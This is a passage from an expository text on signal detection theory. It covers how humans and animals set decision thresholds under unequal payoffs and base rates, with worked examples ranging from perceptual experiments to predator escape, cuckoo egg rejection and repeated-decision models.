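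*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (2021) describes measuring bias from the best cutoff. If bias were measured from the midpoint instead, an observer who ignored the payoffs would appear unbiased.

Estimating k precisely takes a lot of data. With 100 trials of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for this observer's k runs from about 0.38 to 1.02. An observer who ignored the payoffs would have a k of 1, so the experimenter cannot quite rule out that this one did. If an observer has no false alarms, the inverse of Φ is infinite. Landy describes two common remedies: adding half a trial to both counts in the affected row, or to all four counts. With no false alarms in 20 trials, either remedy gives a false-alarm rate of 2.4%.

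### How far people move

When experimenters change the payoffs or the base rate, people usually move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this conservatism, and Landy cites studies from the 1960s onwards that found it.

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 online participants two squares for 300 milliseconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and asked which had more. On some trials, a cue showed that a correct answer was worth 3 points on one side and 1 point on the other. On others, a cue showed that one side was three times as likely to be correct. Either cue calls for a threefold change in k, so the best cutoff is the same for both at a given separation. Participants saw the cue before the dots in some conditions and after them in others, and never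 learned whether an individual answer was right.

The table shows the median shift from the midpoint, in standard deviations, averaged over shifts to the left and right. The last column gives the payoff or probability ratio that would have justified the actual shift.

| Cue | Actual shift | Best shift | Share of best shift | Ratio that fits the actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, before the dots | 0.57 | 0.78 | 73% | 2.2 to 1 |
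| Probability, after the dots | 0.71 | 0.93 | 76% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Reward, before the dots | 0.21 | 0.68 | 31% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Reward, after the dots | 0.27 | 0.74 | 36% | 1.5 to 1 |

Participants clearly shifted their cutoffs too little for rewards, but whether they also did so for probabilities depends on what odds they believed. The cue indicated odds of 3 to 1, but it was correct on only 66% of trials, or about 2 to 1. At that frequency, the best shifts would have been about 0.47 and 0.56, so participants moved their cutoffs further than the true odds justified. Zheng and colleagues found that cutoffs were the same in both halves of the experiment, which suggests that people kept believing the cue. If so, 3 to 1 is the right standard for judging their decisions.

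People also move their cutoffs in the same direction in other tasks. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* (2025) reports two studies in which people tried to detect very faint touches. The experimenters told participants how probable a touch was, at the start of each block in one study (43 people) and before every trial in the other (39 people). In both studies the cutoff was 0.21 standard deviations lower when a touch was more probable. For someone with a separation of 2, that changes k by a factor of only 1.5.

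People's cutoffs are furthest from the best one when the evidence is weak. In *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* (2011), participants responded after various delays, with a larger reward for one answer. Four shifted towards the better-paid answer, and one did not respond to the rewards. The four were furthest from the best cutoff at short delays, when they had the least evidence. If one answer pays three times as much as the other, the best shift is 0.55 standard deviations when the two distributions are 2 standard deviations apart, and 2.2 when they are 0.5 apart. Someone with almost no evidence should therefore nearly always choose the better-paid answer, which these participants were reluctant to do.

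### Why they stop short

One explanation is that shifting the threshold too little barely lowers the score. In the reward condition with the cue before the dots, the best shift of 0.68 implies a separation of about 1.6. A participant who ignored the cue would then earn 94.5% of the highest possible score. The actual shift of 0.21 raises this to 97.5%, so less than a third of the best shift achieves more than half of the possible gain. With no feedback on individual trials, few people could notice the remaining 2.5% shortfall.

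But if people make these mistakes because they lose little by them, they should err in both directions. Overshooting the best cutoff by the same distance would lose them only 1.6%, so a participant unsure where it lay would do better to move too far than not far enough. A flat optimum explains why people stay wrong, but not why they start near the midpoint. It also doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of cue, because a 3 to 1 reward and a believed 3 to 1 probability produce the same percentage loss at every cutoff.

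Distorted probabilities could explain part of the pattern. If people treat a 75% chance as 69%, they will shift their threshold by 73% of the right amount, as participants did for the first probability cue. But the shortfall was larger for the reward cues, even though these left the two sides equally likely and so gave people no unequal base rate to distort.

People may also be responding correctly to noise that doesn't follow a normal curve. Landy cites a proposal that the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Suppose the separation is 1.6 standard deviations and an observer chooses the best cutoff for a threefold payoff under this distribution. An experimenter who assumed normal curves would calculate that the observer had moved only 64% of the required distance. Again, the error would be the same for rewards and probabilities.

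*Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (2019) tested these explanations by comparing two tasks with the same underlying probabilities. Participants chose between two categories in one task and set the cutoff directly in the other. If their conservatism came only from misjudging the probabilities or the noise, they should have been equally conservative in both. They were conservative in both tasks, but significantly more so when choosing categories. Misjudgement could still explain the conservatism common to both tasks, but the extra conservatism needs another explanation. One candidate is probability matching, in which a person who thinks one category is 75% likely chooses it 75% of the time instead of always.

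For rewards, people may also care about being right. W. Todd Maddox and Corey Bohil proposed that observers trade points against accuracy. With a base rate of one half, moving the cutoff to earn more points means giving more wrong answers, and accuracy falls from 79% to 74% at the best cutoff for the reward cue. With a probability cue, the cutoff that earns the most points is also the most accurate. This fits the difference in the table. The actual shift of 0.21 did not maximise points, but by the threshold formula it would be right for someone who valued a correct answer at about 4 points in addition to the 1 or 3 on offer.

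### Learning a threshold from rewards

Animals cannot be told the payoffs, so they have to learn them from the rewards they receive. When an animal chooses between two options with no perceptual uncertainty, its behaviour often follows Richard Herrnstein's matching law, which says that the share of responses to each option equals the share of rewards from it. A more general version raises the ratio of rewards to a power a, which measures sensitivity to reward and is usually below 1.

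Davison and Tustin extended this to signals that are hard to tell apart. Their law applies to each kind of trial separately. With no built-in preference for either response,

- on signal trials, the odds of responding "signal" are (reward ratio)^a × D,
- on no-signal trials, the odds of responding "signal" are (reward ratio)^a / D.

The reward ratio is the number of rewards earned from "signal" responses divided by the number from "no signal" responses. D measures how easily the animal can tell a signal from no signal, and equals 4 for an animal that is right 80% of the time when rewards are equal.

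Suppose signals appear on half of the trials, and a correct "signal" response is three times as likely to earn a reward as a correct "no signal" response. If a is 0.5, the animal settles at a reward ratio of 4. Its odds of responding "signal" are then 2 × 4 = 8 on signal trials and 2/4 on no-signal trials, giving 89% hits and 33% false alarms. The reward ratio is above 3 because the animal responds "signal" more often and so collects more of the rewards for that response. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of a and compares the results with the cutoff that earns the most rewards.

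| Behaviour | Hits | False alarms | Share of highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 99.7% |
| Earns the most | 91.3% | 39.5% | 100% |
| a = 0.7 | 92.4% | 43.1% | 99.9% |
| a = 0.9 | 95.9% | 59.2% | 98.2% |

An animal with low sensitivity to reward doesn't shift its cutoff far enough to reach the best one, and an animal with high sensitivity shifts it too far. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, note that in experiments with unequal rewards, people usually shift too little, while animals sometimes shift too far.

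The law describes where behaviour settles but not how an animal gets there. Earlier models moved the cutoff by a fixed amount after each trial. If the animal learns only from errors, some versions lead it to respond "signal" as often as signals occur, whatever the rewards, which animals don't do. If it learns only from rewards, each reward makes the rewarded response more likely, and the cutoff can keep shifting until the animal always gives the same answer.

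Koß and colleagues solve this by letting the step size depend on where the cutoff is. A reward for responding "signal" still lowers the cutoff, but these steps shrink as the cutoff gets lower, while steps in the other direction grow. The two balance at the cutoff the Davison–Tustin law predicts. The model also fitted data from rats that poked their noses into one of two ports to report which of two bands of noise they had heard, with unequal chances of a reward for correct responses.

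This kind of learning can be distinguished from tracking the base rate. McCarthy and Davison controlled the ratio of rewards that animals received from two responses. When they held that ratio fixed and changed how often each stimulus appeared, the animals' response ratios stayed the same. Changing the ratio of rewards did change them. An animal that tracked the base rate would have responded to the first change too. The participants in Zheng and colleagues' study had no feedback on individual trials and shifted their thresholds using the cues alone, so learning from reward cannot explain their conservatism. The model also estimates a from the data and does not explain why a is lower in some species or tasks than in others.

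### Holding a false-alarm limit

An observer could also use the lemma's criterion, which is to catch as many signals as possible while keeping false alarms within a limit. Experimenters can move people's thresholds just by asking, and Landy lists a request to be conservative about saying "yes" as one way to trace an ROC curve. A numerical limit is harder to meet because the observer has to know how often noise alone passes the cutoff, which requires feedback on no-signal trials.

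Checking whether an observer stays within a false-alarm limit also takes many trials. An observer whose true false-alarm rate is 10% will produce from 5 to 16 false alarms in 95% of blocks with 100 no-signal trials, so a block with 14 does not show that the observer broke a 10% limit.

Making the signals fainter gives a sharper test. An observer who holds a false-alarm limit should keep the same cutoff and miss more signals. One who holds k at 1 should lower the cutoff to stay midway between the curves, so if the separation falls from 2 to 1, the false-alarm rate rises from 16% to 31%. *Decision Criterion Dynamics in Animals Performing an Auditory Detection Task* (2014) describes animals that listened for sounds in alternating easy and hard blocks. Their false-alarm rate was significantly higher in the hard blocks, even though no-signal trials are the same in both. The task set no false-alarm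 limit, and the animals' behaviour is closer to a constant k than to a constant α.

The test works only if easy and hard signals come in separate blocks. When an experimenter mixes them at random, the observer can't tell which strength to expect and has to use one cutoff for all of them.

### When the measurement misleads

An experimenter cannot tell from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates whether the two curves are equally wide. Suppose the observer with 90% hits and 20% false alarms has a signal curve 25% wider than the noise curve. The likelihood ratio at the cutoff is then 0.50 instead of 0.63, so at even odds the cutoff fits payoffs that make a miss 2 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 1.6 times. Checking the widths takes several points on the ROC curve. Confidence ratings on a five-point scale give four, because the experimenter can draw the line between "no" and "yes"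 after any of the first four ratings. If the curves are normal and equally wide, the points fall on a straight line with a slope of 1 once both rates are converted with the inverse of Φ. The slope is 0.8 if the signal curve is 25% wider.

An unstable threshold makes people look more conservative than they are. If the cutoff varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation s times that of the noise, the measured logarithm of k equals the logarithm at the average cutoff divided by 1 + s². An observer whose average cutoff is correct for a k of 1/3, but varies with an s of 0.5, will appear to have a k of 0.42. Zheng and colleagues found that the measured separation drops when people have to use a shifted cutoff, and they model the drop as variation in the cutoff. They also used the reduced separation to calculate the best shifts, which makes those shifts larger. Some of the conservatism in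 their results may therefore come from variability in the cutoff rather than a misplaced average.

When false alarms are very rare, it is hard to tell a stricter threshold from poorer perception. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) discusses tasks in which people watch for rare targets and detect fewer of them as time passes. Researchers have usually attributed this decline to a loss of sensitivity. Suppose the hit rate falls from 80% to 60% and the false-alarm rate starts at 1%. The false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.2% if only the threshold changed, but would stay at 1% if sensitivity fell and the threshold stayed the same. Over 200 no-signal trials, we would expect about 0.4 false alarms in the first case and 2 in the second, a difference too small to detect in one person. Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest changing the instructions, rewards or target frequency so that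 people start with more false alarms.

People may also combine the base rate and payoffs differently from what theory predicts. In theory, their effects on the cutoff add up, so a 3 to 1 probability and a 3 to 1 payoff favouring the same answer should shift it twice as far as either alone. Landy cites a 2020 experiment whose results contradict this. A cost ratio inferred under one base rate may therefore not predict what the same person will do under another.

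Outside the laboratory, nobody controls the payoffs. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards write in *Costs and Payoffs In Perceptual Research* that every perception researcher needs good reasons to believe that a subject's responses faithfully report what happened in the subject's head. A baggage screener's responses also reflect impatient passengers, a supervisor's opinion and the fear of being the one who missed a bomb. The high cost of a miss favors a low threshold, but weapons are rare, which favors a high one. Landy reports evidence that people choose poorly when base rates are far from one half.

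If a screener has a k of 0.63 and one bag in 10,000 contains a weapon, the threshold fits someone for whom a miss is as bad as about 16,000 needless searches. If the screener believes the rate is one in 1,000, the figure is about 1,600. A manager who wants to correct the threshold needs to know which rate the screener believes, because telling the screener the true rate would help only if the screener has it wrong.

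## Predicting an animal's threshold from the costs of its errors

A wild animal's errors lower its fitness, meaning the number of offspring it can expect to leave. A deer may die if it ignores a wolf, and it loses feeding time if it runs from the wind. If biologists can measure these losses, they can use the threshold formula to predict how the animal should behave, instead of inferring the losses from its behaviour.

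### What natural selection favours

Animals with better inherited thresholds leave more descendants, so thresholds should evolve towards the one that minimizes the expected loss of fitness. This process doesn't hold the false-alarm rate at a fixed level. A false alarm matters only for the food, energy or mating opportunities it wastes, and a high false-alarm rate can be best if misses are deadly.

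The same threshold formula applies, where ω is the fitness an animal loses by fleeing when safe divided by the fitness it loses by staying when in danger.

Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, use this model to study when an animal benefits from sensing predators at all. Their example is a jellyfish that detects predators by touch and escapes by swimming fast. In one of their illustrations, its fitness is 40 if it flees from a predator, 0 if it fails to flee, 7 if it stays put in safety and 0.33 if it flees for nothing. A predator is present 25% of the time. The cost ratio is therefore 6.67/40, or 1/6, and k is 0.5. Each unit of separation d lowers the jellyfish's fitness by 1, because sense organs use energy. The next table compares four strategies, assuming the sense organ gives a separation of 1.2.

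| Strategy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flee, with no sense organ | 100% | 0% | 10.25 |
| Limit false alarms to 5% | 5% | 67% | 7.08 |
| Put the cutoff midway between the curves | 27% | 27% | 9.94 |
| Use k = 0.5 | 49% | 12% | 10.40 |

A jellyfish that limited false alarms to the statistician's usual 5% would do much worse than one with no sense organ. Even with the midpoint cutoff, the benefits of sensing do not outweigh its drawbacks. The organ is worth having only if the jellyfish also has a strong bias towards fleeing. Turner and colleagues conclude that biased thresholds can compensate for poor sensors, which would have made it easier for animals to begin using information about their surroundings.

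### The smoke detector principle

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) explains why the body's defences, such as anxiety, coughing and vomiting, so often respond when nothing is wrong. He compares them to a smoke alarm, which is annoying when it goes off over burnt toast but can be fatal if it stays silent during a fire.

In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing costs 100 calories whether or not the lion is there. Staying costs 10,000 calories if it is, and nothing if it isn't. If fleeing gives complete protection, the animal should flee whenever the probability of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. The threshold formula gives the same answer. A needless flight costs 100 calories, and failing to flee from a lion costs 9,900 more than fleeing, so ω is 1/99 and the cutoff on the posterior probability, ω/(1 + ω), is 1%.

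Nesse adds that 99% of responses will then be false alarms. That figure is right for noises that just reach the cutoff, but the animal also flees from noises that are much more likely to come from lions, so the overall share of false alarms is lower. The overall share depends on the base rate and on how well the animal can tell lions from other noises. The next table assumes a separation of 2.

| Noises made by lions | k | Harmless noises that cause flight | Lions missed | Flights that are false alarms |
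|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1.6% | 56% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 16% | 16% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 1/11 | 58% | 1.4% | 84% |

The costs are the same in every row, yet the animal in the top row ignores nearly all harmless noises and more than half of the lions. High costs for misses make an animal willing to act on a small probability of danger, but when lions are rare, most noises do not reach even that probability, so high costs alone do not make the animal jumpy.

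The principle also applies to medicine. Doctors can often suppress a cough or a fever without harming the patient, because the response was unnecessary or stronger than it needed to be. But Nesse warns that blocking a normal defence occasionally leads to disaster, as when a patient whose cough is suppressed after surgery develops pneumonia. In the middle row of the table, preventing 100 flights would save 10,000 calories and do no harm in 95 cases. In the other five the lion is real, and the loss would be about 50,000 calories. A doctor who judged by the usual outcome would think the defence useless. Someone who can tell which alarms are false can block those safely, because they have better information than the body does.

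### Cautious behaviour without mistaken beliefs

In 2000 the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applied similar reasoning to human judgement and named it error management theory. They argued that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest because, over evolutionary history, missing a mating opportunity reduced a man's number of offspring more than being rejected did. They also argued that women tend to underestimate men's willingness to commit because being left by a partner could do them great harm.

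In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues found the same logic in studies of animal signals, immune defences, overconfidence and relations between states, mostly by researchers who did not cite one another. They suggest that most or all psychological biases might follow this logic, since two errors almost never have exactly equal costs. They also expect some biases to do damage today because the costs of errors have changed since those biases evolved.

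In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) object that the theory confuses biased behaviour with biased belief. Unequal costs are a good reason to act on a small probability, but not to think that the probability is large. In their example, a film star will approach any woman who has at least a 1% chance of being interested. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he approaches every woman and 98% turn him down. His beliefs are correct, although an onlooker might call him deluded.

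They also show that people can look strongly biased even when one error is only a few times worse than the other. The lowest probability worth acting on is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, but only 25% when a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm.

We cannot tell from behaviour alone what produced it. In McKay and Efferson's model, a person becomes more willing to act if they think that the opportunity is more likely, that missing it would be worse, or that they are in the kind of situation where the costs are unequal. Different combinations of these beliefs can lead to the same choices. A person could even underestimate one of these factors and make up for it by overestimating another.

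An inflated belief can also do harm if the person already allows for costs. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who multiplies the odds of danger by ten and then also applies the correct cost ratio will behave as if a miss were 100 times as bad. A biased belief helps only when something prevents the person from combining accurate beliefs with the right threshold. McKay and Efferson argue that error management theory needs this assumption and had not stated it.

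Three years later, Johnson and colleagues offered several possible constraints. A biased belief might need less brain tissue than an accurate calculation, or allow faster reactions. It might also be easier to evolve from existing brain structures, or be the best solution that natural selection could reach through small improvements. Each suggestion is reasonable, but needs evidence for the particular bias it is meant to explain.

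One way to look for a biased belief is to make the two errors equally costly. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett, who asked people to predict whether they would find fruit at the next place in a sequence. Correct predictions of fruit and of no fruit earned the same reward. People predicted streaks, although the sequences were as random as coin tosses. Unequal costs cannot explain this, but every way of guessing a coin toss earns the same on average, so people could have guessed in streaks without believing in them. Sequences that switched between fruit and no fruit more often than chance would be a better test, because guessing in streaks would earn less than guessing at random.

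### Accepting nestmates and rejecting intruders

Guards at the entrance to a honeybee nest smell each arriving bee and decide whether to let it in. Nestmates and intruders overlap in smell, so guards sometimes turn away nestmates and sometimes admit intruders. In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve published models of this problem that predict how different an arrival must be before the guard should reject it. If the intruder is the signal, rejecting a nestmate is a false alarm and accepting an intruder is a miss.

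Reeve's models predict that guards should become stricter when intruders are more common or do more damage. Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, describe examples of both effects. When nectar is plentiful, a honeybee colony loses less to robbers, and its guards accept more nestmates and more outsiders. This fits a change in costs, although robbing may also become less frequent when nectar is plentiful elsewhere. The scarlet kingsnake, a harmless species that resembles the venomous coral snake, provides an example of the effect of base rates. Predators attack imperfect mimics less where they are more likely to encounter the venomous species.

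Scharf and colleagues reviewed 361 papers that cited Reeve's work. Only 45 derived a hypothesis from the models and tested it. The results agreed with the prediction in 79.5% of these, agreed in part in 11.4% and disagreed in 9.1%. That is a good record, but most of the predictions concerned only the direction of a change, which a guess would often get right.

Sumner and Sumner point out that acceptance rates depend on both the threshold and sensitivity, the separation d, so a change in acceptance does not always mean that the threshold has moved. Suppose guards reject 80% of intruders and 10% of nestmates when food is scarce, but only 60% of intruders when it is plentiful. If they reject only 3% of nestmates when food is plentiful, the separation is still 2.1 and the guards have become more lenient. If they still reject 10% of nestmates, the separation has fallen to 1.5, and the intruders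 may have become harder to recognise, perhaps because both colonies are feeding on the same flowers. An experimenter who tested the guards only with intruders could not tell which had happened.

This distinction helps explain one of the failures in the review. Paper wasps whose nests contained a parasitic wasp should have become stricter, because they met more outsiders. Instead they accepted more outsiders and rejected more nestmates. Moving a threshold makes one error more common and the other less common, so the wasps must have become worse at telling nestmates from outsiders. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasites may manipulate their hosts' recognition system.

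### Cuckoo eggs and reed warblers

Reed warblers face a similar decision when a cuckoo lays an egg in their nest. If they keep it, the cuckoo chick usually pushes out all their own young. If they try to remove it, they may break their own eggs or throw out the wrong one. In 1996 Nick Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik used signal detection theory to estimate when removal is worth the risk. They calculated that the warblers should accept a cuckoo egg that closely matches their own unless the chance of parasitism exceeds a threshold between 19% and 41%.

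Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, counted the costs in eggs. A pair with a normal clutch of four has three eggs left after the cuckoo has removed one, and breaks another 0.3 on average when it removes the cuckoo's. A correct rejection therefore saves 2.7 eggs. At one parasitised site, Davies and Brooke had found that warblers correctly reject a matching cuckoo egg 19% of the time. In a nest without a cuckoo egg, a mistaken rejection costs one egg. If the pair makes that mistake with probability e, rejecting pays only when

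e < 0.19 × 2.7 × π/(1 − π),

where π is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg. The limit on e is 5.1% where cuckoos use 9% of nests, 0.5% where they use 1%, and 0.15% where they use 0.3%. The cost ratio is 1/2.7 in each case, so only the base rate makes the difference.

Lindholm placed model cuckoo eggs in reed warbler nests at four British sites with parasitism rates of 0%, 0%, 0.3% and 9%. The warblers rejected more eggs where parasitism was more common. Inherited differences are an unlikely explanation because the populations mix, with reed warblers breeding on average nearly 50 km from where they hatched. At the 9% site, rejection also fell late in the season, when fewer cuckoos were laying. Lindholm tested for the same decline at two of the less threatened sites and did not find it.

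Direct attempts to change the birds' estimate of the risk gave mixed results. Davies and Brooke had found that warblers at the 9% site rejected more eggs after seeing a stuffed cuckoo at the nest. Lindholm repeated this at two sites with little or no parasitism and found no effect, even after adding recorded calls and hours of exposure at one of them. The birds may not have found the stuffed cuckoo convincing, or a single sighting may matter only where real cuckoos are around. Lindholm also moved 35 warblers from the 9% site to an unparasitised one, but found only two of their nests. Both pairs accepted the model egg, but two nests are too few to support a conclusion.

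Warblers at an unparasitised site sometimes pecked hard at the solid model egg, up to 100 times in half an hour, and then kept it. They had evidently noticed that something was wrong. When Lindholm painted one of the birds' own eggs brown, which left it easy to break, they rejected it more often than the model. A lower cost of removal would explain this, but the brown egg also looked different from the speckled white model, so it may have been easier to recognise.

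### Mice, food and a looming shadow

In a laboratory study, *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the value of food directly. Mice ran along a corridor to a place that offered sugar water, plain water or nothing. As a mouse got close, a dark disc with either low or high contrast against its background expanded overhead like a diving bird of prey. Across all the experiments (140 mice, 3,862 trials), the mice fled at once in 12% of trials, paused and then fled in 43%, froze in 6% and did not react in 39%.

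A mouse loses more by leaving sugar water than by leaving an empty corridor, so a better reward should raise k and make the mouse less willing to flee. The experiment also varied the disc's contrast, which changes the strength of the evidence, and repeated harmless discs, which should lower the mouse's estimate of the danger.

The first few discs frightened the mice so much that the reward made no clear difference. Once the mice were used to the low-contrast disc, those offered a better reward fled less, moved a shorter distance away and stayed longer near the sugar water, as predicted. With the high-contrast disc, the effect reversed, and mice offered a better reward were more likely to flee at once.

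The threshold formula does not predict that reversal, because sugar water raises the cost of a false alarm whatever the disc looks like. Li and colleagues suggest that valuable food makes mice more vigilant when the threat is strong. The mice also ran towards the reward more slowly, waited longer between visits and reacted faster to the disc, which supports this explanation. If so, the reward changed both how the mice processed the evidence and what they stood to lose. The groups had only 8 to 13 mice each, all male.

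### When danger lasts

*The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) shows that prey should sometimes flee less readily when predators are more common, the opposite of what the threshold formula predicts. The formula treats each decision as if it were the only one, with fixed payoffs. But an animal that flees today has to eat tomorrow, and if predators are still common then, it has only postponed the risk and will face it hungrier.

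In a small version of their model, an animal has one or two units of food reserves and reproduces if it reaches three. At each step it either forages or flees.

1. Foraging adds one unit if no predator is present and kills the animal if one is.
2. Fleeing is always safe but uses up one unit.
3. An animal with no reserves starves.

With one unit left, the animal has to forage whatever it sees or hears, because fleeing would starve it. With two units it has a real choice. Let V₁ and V₂ be its chances of eventually reproducing from one and two units, and let π be the chance of a predator at each step. Then

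V₁ = (1 − π)V₂ and V₂ = (1 − π)(1 − α) + [(1 − π)α + π(1 − β)]V₁.

The first term of V₂ is the chance that the animal forages safely and reproduces. The second is the chance that it flees, with or without good reason, and carries on from one unit.

A needless flight takes the animal from certain reproduction to V₁, so it costs 1 − V₁. Failing to flee from a predator costs V₁, which is all the future the animal would have had. The best threshold is therefore

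k = [(1 − π)/π] × (1 − V₁)/V₁.

Since V₁ depends on the threshold, one has to try different thresholds until V₂ is as high as possible. The next table gives the results for a separation of 2. The last column shows what the one-decision formula would predict if the cost ratio stayed at its value in the top row.

| Chance of a predator at each step | V₁ | Cost ratio ω | Best k | False-alarm rate | False-alarm rate if ω stayed at 0.075 |
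|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.93 | 0.075 | 1.43 | 12% | 12% |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.85 | 9.5% | 45% |
| 50% | 0.29 | 2.5 | 2.47 | 7.3% | 62% |

As the chance of a predator rises from 5% to 30%, the odds against one fall to about an eighth of what they were, which alone would make the animal much quicker to flee. But the cost ratio rises more than tenfold, because losing a unit of food matters more when replacing it is dangerous, and death is a smaller loss when the animal has less of a future. The best threshold therefore rises, and the animal needs stronger evidence before it runs.

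Trimmer and colleagues find the same pattern in a larger model, in which the animal needs ten units to reproduce. It also appears when the animal is trying to survive for a fixed period, as a small bird does in winter. McNamara and Trimmer (2019), in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, show that the reversal remains when the animal has to use the same threshold at every level of reserves, so it does not come from starving animals taking desperate risks.

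Suppose that an animal in the small model also has a 10% chance of dying at each step from disease or accident, so that waiting is itself risky. The middle column of the next table shows the effect on k. In the last column, the animal runs the same added risk but keeps its reserves at two units when it flees.

| Chance of a predator at each step | k with no other deaths | k with other deaths | k with other deaths, if fleeing uses no reserves |
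|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.43 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 1.85 | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 2.47 | 3.5 | 0.42 |

When animals also die from other causes, k falls and then rises as predators become more common, so the usual prediction holds when predators are fairly rare and fails when they are common. Trimmer and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, this U-shape occurs for every level of background mortality. If fleeing uses no reserves, k falls throughout and the usual prediction holds.

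How long the danger lasts also matters. If predators are common now but will probably leave soon, the animal does better to hide and eat later, but hiding gains little if they are likely to stay. Trimmer and colleagues cite a supporting study in which cichlid fish that had lived with a high background risk reacted less strongly to chemical alarm cues than fish from safer conditions. They add that the wider evidence is mixed, with clearer support when animals have had more time to learn how dangerous their surroundings are.

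The reversal also matters for judging animal welfare. Under the repeated-decision model, animals that expect constant danger may be calmer than others because they would lose too much by reacting to every sign of it. A researcher comparing two cages could therefore be wrong to conclude that the animals that startle more at an ambiguous sound feel more threatened.

Similar limits apply to animals that listen to other species. Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, model prey that flee when they hear another species' alarm. Hornbills, for instance, respond to monkeys' alarm calls for eagles, which also hunt hornbills, but not to their calls for leopards, which rarely hunt them. In the model, eavesdropping usually becomes more valuable as predators become more common, but it can stop being worthwhile when predation is very high, because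 prey that fled from every alarm would run out of energy.

### A second standard model

Holen and Sherratt (2020) reply that biologists had already used signal detection theory to model repeated encounters, for predators choosing prey, animals searching for mates and animals deciding whether to help relatives. They show that these models are versions of a second standard model, alongside the familiar one that maximises the payoff from each encounter. In the second model, making bad outcomes more common can make an animal either more or less willing to take a chance.

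An animal becomes more willing only if the bad outcome is worse than the alternatives but better than nothing. In mimicry, for example, a predator often cannot be sure whether a prey animal is a mimic or the species that the mimic resembles, known as the model (Lynn, 2005). Suppose the predator spends a minute finding each prey animal and a minute eating it, and that mimics provide 10 calories and models only 2.

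A predator that can tell models from mimics should eat only mimics if half of the prey are models, because it would gain 3.3 calories a minute that way and 3.0 by eating everything. If nine-tenths are models, it should eat both, because mimics take so long to find that eating only them brings in 0.9 calories a minute, compared with 1.4 for eating everything. A predator that is unsure which is which should likewise become less selective as models become more common. But if models were poisonous and the predator lost 5 calories by eating one, eating them would never be worthwhile, however common they were.

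Holen and Sherratt therefore find that some classic predictions about mimicry reverse when models are merely unprofitable, but not when they are harmful. Their account narrows Trimmer and colleagues' criticism. The one-decision formula is still correct for a given set of payoffs, but it is a mistake to hold those payoffs fixed while changing how often the animal will meet the same problem again.

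### Measuring costs separately from behaviour

A biologist who observes a threshold can always find a cost ratio to match it. Suppose 1% of noises come from predators. Prey with a k of 0.1 behave as if a miss were 990 times as bad as a false alarm, and prey with a k of 10 as if it were about 10 times as bad. Either figure could sound reasonable for an animal that might be eaten. If the biologist chooses the figure after seeing the behaviour, no result could count against the theory. The same problem affects the claim that error management explains most human biases, because a theorist can attribute optimism to costly missed opportunities and pessimism to costly mistakes.

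A real test requires estimates of the costs, the base rate and the two distributions of evidence from sources other than the threshold itself. *Optimal Predator Risk Assessment by the Sonar-Jamming Arctiine Moth Bertholdia trigona* (Corcoran, Wagner and Conner, 2013) provides such estimates for the distributions. The moth dives away from bats while making clicks that jam their sonar. The researchers hung silent moths of another species from a pole outdoors and recorded the bat calls that reached them, both when a bat attacked the tethered moth and when it attacked another moth nearby. In a laboratory, they played artificial calls to eight of the clicking moths to find out what made them click. The moths' thresholds closely matched the predicted best thresholds for telling the two kinds of attack apart while bats were searching and approaching. This is strong evidence that the moths' hearing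 suits the signals they meet, but the study did not measure the cost of a needless dive.

Lindholm's egg counts come closer to measuring costs, since they put both errors in the same unit without using the birds' rejection rates at the four sites. The missing quantity is e, the rate at which pairs in unparasitised nests throw out their own eggs. Researchers could test the model by measuring e at each site. If the model is right, pairs that try to reject should make this mistake in fewer than 0.15% of nests where parasitism is 0.3%, and in fewer than 5.1% where it is 9%.

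When researchers cannot measure costs in numbers of offspring, they can estimate a cost in one condition and use it to predict behaviour in another. Li and colleagues partly did this with the mice. They fitted a value for each reward from behaviour under the low-contrast disc and used the same values for the high-contrast one. These values alone would have predicted less fleeing for sugar water, but the mice fled more. To reproduce this, Li and colleagues had to let the strength of the threat rise with the reward, from 1.44 with no reward to 2.55 with sugar water. The simple cost explanation therefore failed a genuine test. The rise in threat strength was fitted to the data, so testing the vigilance explanation requires a new experiment that measures vigilance before the disc appears and uses it to predict the response.

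An experimenter could also test the one-decision and repeated-decision models directly by varying how common simulated attacks are and, separately, how long a dangerous period lasts, while making sure that animals lose food when they hide. Both models predict that more frequent attacks will lower the threshold if the danger soon passes. If the danger persists, the repeated-decision model predicts a higher threshold once attacks are common enough. The experimenter would have to estimate k from responses with and without an attack, rather than just count how often the animals flee. In the small model without other deaths, an animal with two units of food flees on 15% of steps when the chance of a predator is 5% and on 39% when it is 50%, even though its threshold is higher in the second case.
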